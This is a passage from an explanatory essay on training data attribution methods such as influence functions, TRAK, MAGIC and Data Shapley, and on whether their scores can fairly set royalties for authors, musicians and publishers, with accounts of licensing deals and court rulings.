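Give each text i a multiplier mᵢ, which is 1 if the developer uses the text normally and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Training looks for the model weights θ that make the total loss, the sum of mᵢ × ℓᵢ(θ), as small as possible, where ℓᵢ is the loss on text i. At the minimum, the slope is zero:

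sum of mᵢ × ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss on text i would change if that weight rose slightly. If mᵢ changes a little, θ has to shift to keep the sum at zero:

∇ℓᵢ + H × (dθ/dmᵢ) = 0, so dθ/dmᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the total loss changes as the weights change. Now let q be the model's loss on some output we want to explain. Removing text i lowers mᵢ by 1, so if we treat the effect as a straight line,

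change in q when text i is removed ≈ ∇q · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

A positive score means the model would do worse on that output without the text.

To see how accurate the linear approximation is, suppose a model with a single weight is trained on the examples 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing half the sum of squared errors. The weight ends up at their average, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the weight by 1.33. The true drop is 2, since the average of 2 and 4 is 3. If the training set instead has a hundred copies of each number, the predicted drop from removing one 9 is 0.01333 and the true drop is 0.01338. The approximation gets worse as the share of data removed grows.

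Real models break the other assumptions too. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer quite predicts the effect of removing a text.

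The full Hessian of a large model is also too big to use. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time using much smaller matrices.

TRAK (2023) and LoGra (2024) save more by compressing the gradients. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving how similar it is to other gradients. It then compares each training text's compressed gradient with the output's, corrects for curvature, and can average the results over several trained models. A layer's gradient is built from two smaller pieces, the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its output, and LoGra compresses each piece separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million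 numbers. If LoGra reduces each side to 64 numbers, it stores only 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per text for that layer.

### Two copies of the same text

These methods all estimate the effect of removing one text from the full training set, but these estimates are a poor basis for payment when texts overlap. Suppose a training set has three texts, two of them identical. Including at least one of the copies raises a test score by 12 points, and including the third text raises it by 6.

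| Method | First copy | Second copy | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Datamodel, each text kept 90% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Datamodel, each text kept 50% of the time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Suppose a model is trained on three texts, two of which are identical. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains, so both copies have a leave-one-out score of zero. A developer who divided the data money in proportion to these scores would give all of it to the owner of the third text.

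Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records how each model does on some output, and fits a formula that predicts the result by adding up one coefficient for each text in the subset. In the example, a copy adds 12 points only when the other copy is missing. If each text has a 90% chance of being in a subset, the other copy is missing a tenth of the time, so the coefficient is 1.2. If the chance is 50%, the coefficient is 6. The researcher's choice of subset size therefore changes how much credit duplicates receive.

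Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, averages what a text adds over every order in which the texts could join the training set. Each copy comes before the other in half of the orders, so it gets half of the 12 points. Data Shapley gives the same result as averaging the datamodel coefficients over every chance of inclusion from 0% to 100%, much as Aumann–Shapley prices average marginal products over every scale. With a third copy, each would get 4 points from Data Shapley but only 3 from a datamodel with 50% subsets, so the datamodel would leave 3 of the 18 points unassigned.

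Data Shapley takes even more computation than leave-one-out. The simple method trains 10,000 models for one random order of 10,000 texts, and a good estimate needs many orders. In-Run Data Shapley, from 2025, avoids this by dividing up the progress made during a single training run. According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), it uses a Taylor expansion, an approximation by successively finer corrections, during the backward pass that training already requires. Jiachen Wang, the first author on In-Run Data Shapley, also led the royalty proposal that pays copyright owners for each generated picture or text.

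In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights against the gradients of a small batch of texts. If the step size is η, the loss q on a set of test examples falls by approximately

η × sum of (∇q · ∇ℓᵢ) over the texts in the batch

This is a sum with one term per text, so the Shapley value gives each text its own term. The next correction in the expansion involves pairs of texts, and the Shapley value splits each pair's part equally between the two. A text's score is its total credit over all the steps. The calculation takes little compute because it measures only what the text did at the steps where it appeared, not what the model would have been like without it.

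### Predicting what retraining would do

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random part of the training set, often 1%, retrain the model, and record its new loss on a test example. They repeat this for many random removals, then compare the recorded losses with the ones the method predicted by adding up its scores for the removed texts. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the method puts the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

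Until recently, methods did poorly on this test. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that existing methods scored about 0.25 for a small image classifier and no better than random guessing for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. Its own method, also called MAGIC, scored 0.96 for the classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The method works backward through every step of the actual training run to calculate exactly how a slight change in each text's multiplier would have changed the final output, rather than assuming that training reached a minimum. The technique for this calculation comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights.

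MAGIC succeeds partly because it addresses a narrower problem. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the texts are random, and no method can attribute that difference to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order fixed when they retrained. This seems right for royalties, since a developer sells one particular model, but some of a data owner's payment may then depend on the random order of the texts.

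MAGIC's other limitation is that explaining each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. If training costs $10 million, explaining one answer would cost $30 million to $50 million. For a single output of the small image classifier, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the time those two methods take stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows.

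Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed by explaining weighted combinations of outputs and then working out the individual scores. With 100 passes through training instead of 500, their method SPELL scored 0.55 on 500 outputs of a small language model, against 0.995 for MAGIC. Their other method, MAGE, aims to recover the scores themselves. On an image classifier, also with 100 passes for 500 outputs, MAGE's scores had a relative error of 0.16 and SPELL's 0.78, but SPELL was better at predicting retraining (0.45 against 0.34). The relative error depends mostly on the outputs that the training data influences strongly, while the usual test, predicting retraining, counts every output equally. Royalties depend on the size of the scores, so the method that predicts retraining better could be worse for setting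 payments.

Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves a limit on the error in predicting how a model would behave if some of its training data were deleted, provided that training is stable in a specific sense.

The results for Gemma cover only fine-tuning. Attribution is much less accurate for pre-training, which uses most of the text. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained models with up to 1.38 billion weights on up to 18.2 billion tokens. Its method learns small adjustments to a model's internal signals that imitate the effect of training on particular subsets, then works out which texts would explain the differences. On the largest model, it achieved a rank correlation of 0.167, which was the best result but accounts for about 3% of the variation in the rankings. LoGra scored 0.114, less than the 0.128 for a method that only measures how similar two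 texts are in meaning.

| Study | What the test covered | Best new method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Fine-tuning a 2-billion-weight model | 0.97 (MAGIC) | No better than chance (older methods) |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 92-million-weight model, 100 passes for 500 outputs | 0.55 (SPELL) | 0.995 (MAGIC, 500 passes) |
| Dagli and colleagues | Pre-training a 1.38-billion-weight model | 0.167 (STRIDE) | 0.114 (LoGra) |

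STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, while Dagli and colleagues estimated that LoGra would take 52. STRIDE saves time by assuming that only a few texts matter for any given output. In the largest setting, it has to estimate the influence of about 11.4 million texts from 1,000 subsets, which it can do only by giving most texts a score of zero. This is reasonable for finding the main sources of an answer, but if royalties were based on these scores, the assumption would determine whose texts earned nothing.

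Claims about scale can refer to the size of the model or to the amount of text. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the speed of several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, but scored only 512 passages in each test. They checked accuracy on models with up to 7 billion weights, again with 512 training passages, by removing 50 of those passages one at a time. For the smallest model, GPT-2, a method designed for a common training algorithm reached a correlation of 0.845, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833, and took less time. None of these studies tested accuracy on anything close to the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model.

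### Finding the text behind a fact

Another kind of test checks whether high-scoring texts contain what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. If the model learned the pattern or fact only when those sentences were present, they checked whether influence functions could find the sentences.

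The share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that were of the right kind varied widely. It was up to 86% for sentences beginning with phrases such as "there are few". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it was at most 30%, though an ordinary keyword search found the right kind every time. For facts, it was at most 35% with one training collection and 26% with Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, because they mentioned half of the fact or used related grammar.

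It would be odd to pay royalties for some of the high-ranking sentences. In the Wikipedia results for one method, 22% of the top sentences had no proper verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that adjusts for the size of each gradient, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

Facts are also harder to trace because a model can learn them indirectly. Even after Sindlinger and colleagues removed the Wikipedia sentences that supported the facts, the retrained model still got right about 60% of the facts the original had learned. It may have guessed some of these from related text. Removing one fact sometimes helped with another. Without "Warsaw" in the training text, the model became better at choosing Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because it had one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

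*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a model invented facts so that it could not learn them indirectly. TRAK, an attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. For EK-FAC, another attribution method, the share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

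Two things make it hard to trace a fact to the documents that state it. The usual scores average over every word in a document, although only a few words state the fact. The standard training loss also has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word. If that probability is 99%, this factor reduces the word's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. The words a model has learned best therefore affect the scores least, which may be why repetition makes facts harder to trace.

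Removing the factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised one simple method's result from 1% to 100% in one setting. The first correction also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40% with the correction, compared with 8% without it. This is good evidence that the gradients contain the information and that existing methods used it badly. But keyword search still performed well, and *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers data selection, toxicity filtering and factual attribution, found that no method was best at every task and that simple alternatives were sometimes good enough.

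### Why the scores are not in dollars

The methods for tracing a model's behavior to its data measure things that customers don't pay for. Influence functions, TRAK, LoGra and MAGIC usually measure a change in the model's loss on one output. Data Shapley and In-Run Data Shapley usually measure performance on a chosen set of examples, which may be a benchmark. Datamodels can use any number that describes a trained model.

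Weighting each output by what customers pay for it is difficult when a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for poems and tax advice. A text that slightly lowers the model's loss also may not change whether anyone subscribes. To measure what the text adds to revenue, the developer would have to sell versions of the model trained with and without it.

A score can help with a decision even if it measures value poorly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on general instructions and, at each step, dropped the half of the batch that seemed least useful for summarizing conversations. This lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on that task from 6.31 to as low as 4.87. The dropped texts could still have been valuable for other tasks. Dagli and colleagues used attribution to choose training examples for 66 tasks. The attribution methods LoGra and STRIDE both scored about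 50, against 43 for random choice, but a method based on matching words scored almost as high, at 49.5.

The scores also measure only the influence that examples have already had. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the most influential examples so far are not necessarily the ones to show a model next. The scores are therefore more relevant to an owner asking for royalties on existing text than to a developer deciding which archive to license, who needs to know what more text of that kind would add.

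### Crediting documents used for an answer

Many chatbots and search engines look up documents when a user asks a question and write the answer from them. This makes attribution much easier, because the list of documents is short and the system can test the influence of any one of them by answering again without it, with one more query. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe attribution for language models as still largely unsolved in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, and note that commercial services don't disclose their training data.

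Even for six documents, computing the exact Shapley value requires generating an answer for each of 64 combinations, which is too slow for a search engine. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids this by using a language model to split the original answer into key points and score how well each document supports each point. For each point, a group of documents gets the highest score of any document in the group. The group's value is the sum of these scores.

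This turns each key point into the runway problem. Suppose one document supports a point with a score of 0.9, another with 0.6 and a third not at all. The first two split 0.6 equally and the first also gets the remaining 0.3, so the first receives 0.6 and the second 0.3. Two identical documents that each score 0.9 receive 0.45 each, while leave-one-out would give both nothing.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 300 questions, each with six candidate documents that people had marked relevant or irrelevant. On one set of 100 questions, the overlap between MaxShapley's top documents and the ones people had marked relevant was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation. KernelSHAP, the strongest competing approximation, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well.

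The exact calculation is also an imperfect standard, because it relies on a language model to grade whole answers. In one case, the grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing. MaxShapley relies on narrower judgments, which may be why its results matched people's judgments better than the exact calculation's did on two of the three sets of questions.

Its scores measure whether a document supports the answer, so a document can earn credit even if the model could have answered from its training alone. A second document that confirms the first adds nothing to the total, though a reader might trust the answer more because of it. Patel and colleagues suggest giving extra value for such confirmation in future versions. The scores also give no credit to the people whose text was used to train the model to read the documents and write sentences. A developer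 who wanted to pay them would need a separate pool of money for training data.

### When the pieces add up

Dividing credit among pieces of training data is easier in one respect than dividing it between data and compute. There is no model without both data and compute, so nearly all of the value is joint. But removing one book out of a million leaves almost the same model, and the same experiment works for every book. If the effects of different texts added up, leave-one-out, datamodels and Data Shapley would all give the same shares.

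MAGIC predicts the effect of removing many texts by adding up their separate effects, and its results suggest that this is often close to correct for small removals. The accuracy depends on the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, MAGIC's score for an image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. For a small language model, the score stayed above 0.99.

The usual test rarely detects errors in how a method values duplicated texts. If researchers remove a random 1% of the texts, they remove both copies of a duplicated text only about once in 10,000 tries, so a method that assigns zero value to both copies can still score close to 1. To detect this error, researchers would have to remove all versions of a text together. They would first have to decide which texts count as versions of each other, which is easy for exact copies but hard for 50 news reports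 of the same event.

Rare facts cause a different problem. Suppose only one local newspaper names the mayor of a small town. Removing its article could make the model unable to answer questions about the mayor, but the article would earn nothing if the developer scored no answers to such questions. Scoring more answers raises the cost, and the methods may miss the article anyway. Sindlinger and colleagues got weak results for facts even though they tested only those whose two halves appeared together at least ten times. In Wikipedia, 3,221 of the 7,731 facts they started with met that threshold.

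Two identical texts can receive different credit if the model sees them at different times. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and should be 10, and each copy of the text moves it halfway to 10. If the loss is half the squared distance, the first copy reduces it from 50 to 12.5 and the second from 12.5 to about 3.1. A method that credits progress during training gives the first copy 80% of the credit and the second 20%. Yet leaving out either copy would have the same effect, since the model would stop at 5 in both cases. Averaging over many random orders would make the payments equal, but the developer would need many training runs and would be paying for what the texts did in models it never sold.

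## Whether attribution scores can set payments

A score can predict a model's behavior accurately and still be a bad basis for pay, because the developer may be able to change it cheaply or choose the test that produces it. The Shapley royalty share, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, shows how such payments might work. It divides the money from a single generated picture or text, x, using two formulas:

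value of group S = log p_S(x)

payment to owner i = β × φ_i / (φ_1 + … + φ_n)

Here p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the works of group S would generate x, φ_i is owner i's Shapley value, and β is the fraction of the revenue set aside for all owners. Negative Shapley values count as zero. If a user pays $1 for a picture, β is 30%, and one painter has half the total Shapley value, that painter gets 15 cents.

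Wang and colleagues tested the formula on four painters, the logos of four brands (Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google) and five collections of text. Owners generally got the largest shares for output that resembled their own work, and a picture that mixed several painters' styles earned money for each of them. When the model drew a logo for Coca-Cola or DHL instead, the four brands got nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues welcome this because nobody gets a disproportionate amount. But the four brands would still collect the whole royalty for a picture their logos had contributed very little to, because the formula divides by the sum of the Shapley values, however small that sum is.

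The formula also leaves β to the developer. As an alternative, Wang and colleagues add the developer to the calculation as a participant without whom no group can produce anything. In their tests, the developer got a much larger share than any owner. That share depends on how the owners' works overlap. With four owners whose contributions simply add up, the developer gets half. It gets 80% if any one owner's works are enough to produce the picture, and 20% if all four owners' works are needed.

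### Further training that lowers authors' pay

In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could reduce what it owes authors without breaking any rules. They trained a small language model, with about 11 million weights, to predict the next character in 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five of the books as free to the developer and the other 15 as requiring payment to their authors, and repeated the experiment with five different ownership splits.

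Keating and colleagues took their payment rule from *Computational Copyright* (2023), a proposal for music royalties. They gave the model 200 excerpts, ten from each book, and had it continue each one for 256 characters. At five points in each continuation, they ranked every training example by its attribution score and split the payment equally among the top 1,000. The developer kept whatever the free books earned. At first, the authors got 72 cents of every dollar.

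The developer then trained the model further on the paid books. In two versions, the developer also made the model unlearn the free books by adjusting its weights so that it predicted them worse.

| Further training | Authors' pay, TRAK | Authors' pay, LoGra | Correct next characters | Correct style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Paid books only | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) | 60.5% | 82.4% |
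| Plus weak unlearning | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Plus strong unlearning | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) | 48.4% | 82.1% |

The fourth column measures the model's predictions on passages that the paid authors wrote but the model had not trained on. For the last column, another AI model, GPT-4o, classified each continuation by which of the 20 books it sounded like. With strong unlearning, the authors' pay fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, while GPT-4o identified the right book more often than before. The largest loss for a single author was 88.6%, under TRAK.

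The developer did all this without seeing any scores. An independent party held the true texts, examined the model that users were getting, and calculated the payments.

The likely explanation is the size of the gradients that both methods compare. As in fact tracing, the 1 − p factor shrinks the gradient when the model gives the text a high probability p. Suppose a passage by a paid author and one by Shakespeare both start at p = 0.5. If further training raises the author's p to 0.9 and unlearning lowers Shakespeare's to 0.2, the factors become 0.1 and 0.8. Other things being equal, Shakespeare's passage then scores eight times as high as the author's. Keating and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and the payments moved in the predicted direction. Yu and colleagues' fact-tracing correction removes the 1 − p factor and might weaken the effect, but the experiment didn't include it.

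I would be cautious about the headline figure, though.

The share of characters the model predicted correctly fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. If the developer of the $100 million model set aside $30 million for data on these terms, authors would start with $21.6 million, and strong unlearning would save the developer $13.5 million. But such a large drop in accuracy would probably reduce the model's value by more than that. The style test doesn't remove this worry, because a model that had memorized passages could pass it easily. Keating and colleagues suspect that training on the paid books alone caused overfitting, which means the model learned particular passages too closely to do well on new ones.

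This is also a preliminary workshop paper about a tiny model. The Comma models, which were trained on openly licensed text, were more than 600 times larger than it. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and they don't claim that every payment scheme based on attribution has this flaw. The smaller cuts of 7% to 9% may matter more in practice, because companies often have ordinary reasons to train further on their best text and would rarely have an innocent reason to make a model forget Shakespeare.

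### Chance, method and benchmark

Scores can also change without anyone manipulating them. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that randomness in training changes the true effect of removing a text as well as the estimates of that effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how a dataset affects the range of models that training might produce. A royalty based on that range would depend less on the chance outcome of a single training run.

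The noise looks smaller in *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for attribution, where the accuracy of most methods hardly changed across five random seeds. But a method's average accuracy can stay the same while one novelist's score doubles and another's halves. Wang and colleagues expected noise to be a problem mainly for owners of very little data, and minimal when each owner supplies a whole collection.

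Evidence from music is less encouraging. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, trained an audio model on the catalogs of 22 musicians, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalog each time. They compared the true effect of removing each catalog on 200 generated pieces with the scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK. By their standard, at most one musician's scores were precise enough for a contract based mainly on royalties. For six musicians under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, the score tended to fall as the true contribution rose.

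EK-FAC and D-TRAK were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. Dividing each score by the total would remove this difference if the factor were the same for every musician. It would not correct a score with the wrong sign, and several musicians had positive scores under one method and negative scores under the other.

Methods also disagree about whose text matters most. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal signals, similarity in meaning or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. When one method's scores were used to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher,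 accuracy was consistently above 75% only if both methods were of the same type. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This means that a contract promising payment "according to attribution" would leave its most important term undefined. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Their results don't show which methods are wrong, because they didn't compare the methods with the results of retraining, and a method that counts shared words isn't meant to measure the same thing as one that uses gradients.

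Even the exact Shapley value depends on the choice of benchmark, and it discards much of the information used to compute it. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test that covers three subjects equally. In one case, each owner has data on a different subject. In the other, the first two owners have the same data on two subjects, and the third has data on the remaining one. Every owner's Shapley value is one-third in both cases. But the first and third owners' data together would score two-thirds in the first case and a perfect score in the second, so a buyer can't tell from the Shapley values alone which pair to choose.

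That paper is about selecting data. It proves that Shapley values can do no better than guessing when the worth function can be anything, but it also shows that they work well for separating clean data from mislabeled data. The example matters for payments because an owner who sees only the final shares can't reconstruct the test results behind them.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found the opposite problem, that reasonable changes to the scoring can change the shares a great deal. The Shapley formula requires a score for models trained on very few examples. Such models may be useless, so an analyst could either score them as they are or treat them as untrained. In a credit dataset, moving the cutoff for "very few" changed the typical example's payment by about five times the average payment. Changing the relative weight of different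 errors also changed payments, as did switching between squared error and its square root. A dishonest developer could try several defensible versions and report the one that favored its preferred suppliers.

A later paper, *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), independently reports the same sensitivity and offers a way to measure how much a ranking depends on the chosen score. An auditor could use this measure to spot fragile results, but not to decide which score is right.

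### Paying in ways that are harder to manipulate

The simplest defense against Keating and colleagues' method is to fix the authors' total payment before calculating any scores. In their experiment, the developer gained because free and paid books were allotted shares of the same money. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the owners receive β whatever happens to the free books, so making the model forget Shakespeare would save nothing. The developer could still gain by shifting money between authors if it owned some of the works in the pool or had cheaper contracts with some authors.

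Paying groups instead of individuals reduces the effect of noise in the scores. If 100 authors deserve equal amounts and each one's score has an independent error of 50%, the error in their combined payment is only about 5%. Errors that shift all the scores in the same direction don't cancel out, and the group still has to divide the money. The music results also show that a single artist's catalog may be too small a group.

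Zhang and colleagues would adjust the contract to the quality of the evidence. Each musician gets a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the score attributes to their catalog, at this rate:

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

Informativeness is 0 if the score gives no information about the true contribution and 1 if it tracks that contribution perfectly. It was about 0.05 for the typical musician in the study. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate would then be about 2.4%, and nearly all the pay would come from the fixed fee. Later changes in the scores, including any that the developer causes, would not affect that fee. Zhang and colleagues prove that a company interested only in profit would offer no royalty, so their formula applies only if someone also wants pay to reflect contribution. The fee depends on what musicians could earn without the deal, which may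 shrink as AI music competes with theirs.

Other payment rules are designed to get data owners to report their costs honestly. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) simulates a market in which sharing data truly costs one seller 5. The seller did best by reporting a cost of 9 when paid by leave-one-out and 8 when paid by Shapley value. The paper recommends rules from auction theory instead. In the simplest case, the buyer pays the highest cost the seller could have reported without losing the sale. If that limit is $8 million, a seller with a cost of $5 million gets $8 million whether it reports $5 million or $7 million, so it has no reason to lie.

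This becomes expensive when inputs need one another. Suppose that in the $100 million model, data costs its owner $10 million to supply, compute $40 million and research $30 million. The project is worth doing if the total cost is below $100 million, and no smaller combination of inputs covers its costs. Data's owner could therefore have reported a cost of up to $30 million without stopping the project, compute's owner $60 million and research's owner $50 million. Paying those amounts would cost $140 million. Fan and colleagues have no general solution for buyers in such cases. They prove that when the buyer's benefit is also private, no rule can guarantee honesty, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and an efficient outcome together.

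Owners can misreport the data as well as its cost. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that some measures of a dataset's value ignore the answers attached to it, so a supplier of housing data could submit false prices without lowering the dataset's measured value. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a version of the Shapley value that rewards truthful reporting, provided owners believe their real data helps the model most. Neither this version nor the auction rules would stop a developer from retraining its model to lower the scores.

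### Letting the parties choose what to measure

Attribution scores can also serve as evidence in a negotiation instead of setting payments by formula. A publisher might show that a model got worse at legal questions without its archive, and the developer might reply with results from another method. Such disagreement does less damage when no single score decides anyone's income. Each side would still cite the results that suited it, so agreeing on the methods before seeing any results would help. The developer also has most of the evidence. Wührl and colleagues say that reliable valuation would make contributions easier to compare but wouldn't correct unequal bargaining power.

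Under a 2026 framework, creators, users and companies first identify a particular use of the model, such as checking facts or helping novelists. They then negotiate what attribution should achieve before deciding what to credit and how. They can choose among three criteria: whether the output resembles a work, whether the work influenced the model, and whether the developer used the work at all.

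For a fiction-writing assistant, Wührl and colleagues imagine a license fee for all the training text, plus a tiny payment to a story's author whenever the assistant suggests something close to a rare element of that story. The author would get more if the user kept the suggestion. When several works match, the oldest would get priority, which removes the reason to register copies. *Computational Copyright* argues against basing royalties on similarity, because similarity can identify the most influential works but doesn't capture the broader contribution of the rest. The license fee would cover some of that contribution.

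Of the three criteria, use is the hardest to manipulate. Further training can change how much a book influences a model, but neither it nor random variation can change whether the developer trained on the book. An auditor with access to the training records could check this. But use alone doesn't determine how much to pay, so the parties would have to negotiate separate prices for a textbook and a page of spam.

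## Shares set by bargaining, statute and courts

A publisher and a developer can agree on a price without agreeing on what the publisher's text contributed, because each mainly cares about what would happen without a deal. Suppose the developer in the $100 million example already has its compute and research, and one publisher owns all the licensed data and has no other buyer. With free data alone, the developer's model would be worth $40 million, so a deal creates $60 million for the two sides to share. In the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, two equally strong bargainers each get half of what the deal creates:

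publisher's fee = P + ½ × (100 − D − P)

Without a deal, the developer would have D and the publisher would have P. Here D is 40 and P is 0, so the fee is $30 million.

| What the developer would do without a deal | D ($ million, invented) | P | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use free data only | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Use a large openly licensed collection | 75 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Buy a rival's archive for $5 million | 90 | 0 | 5 |
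| Copy the publisher's archive legally | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy it illegally and expect to pay $20 million in damages | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The archive is the same in every row, so the fee changes only because the alternatives do. Vincent makes the related point that free data affects what creators can charge for the rest.

The equal split is an assumption. In the first row, a publisher that can't meet next month's payroll might accept $10 million, and a developer with a launch date might pay $50 million. Any fee from $0 to $60 million leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and the core allows the same range for data.

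A court ruling can suddenly change the alternatives to a licensing deal. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission. Under that ruling, a developer can buy a copy of a book instead of licensing it. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI and held provisionally that OpenAI's training did not infringe ANI's copyright, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. OpenAI has since argued that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on overseas servers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026).

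American courts also disagree about whether authors can complain of losing sales to AI-written books that don't resemble their own. The *Kadrey* court suggested that they can and the *Bartz* court suggested that they can't, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). If higher courts agree with *Kadrey*, P will rise for many authors even though their books are no more useful for training than before.

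### What licenses pay

Companies seldom publish the price of a license. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the deal is multi-year. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal.

Most of the known figures come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits. The Journal also reported that Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors half of a $5,000 fee per book for a three-year training license.

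These prices don't measure what the text is worth for training, because the contracts cover more than training. News Corp also let OpenAI display its current articles in answers, and a publisher that signs is less likely to sue. Training may also be a shrinking part of what publishers sell. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of these deals, explains why it is becoming less common in them. Bargaining power may be one reason, since developers have many substitutes for old articles but few for this morning's news.

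In music, the German rights society GEMA proposed a license in 2024 that would take 30% of an AI music generator's net income. That is an opening demand, and a developer might well refuse it. In 2025, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno. Both settlements included licenses, but the companies didn't publish the rates.

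Google is trying something closer to payment by contribution. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer from its AI products. Google decides what counts as significant. Publishers can leave at any time, so they can judge whether the money is worth having. But they see a monthly total with no explanation of how Google calculated it, so they can't tell whether it reflects what they contributed.

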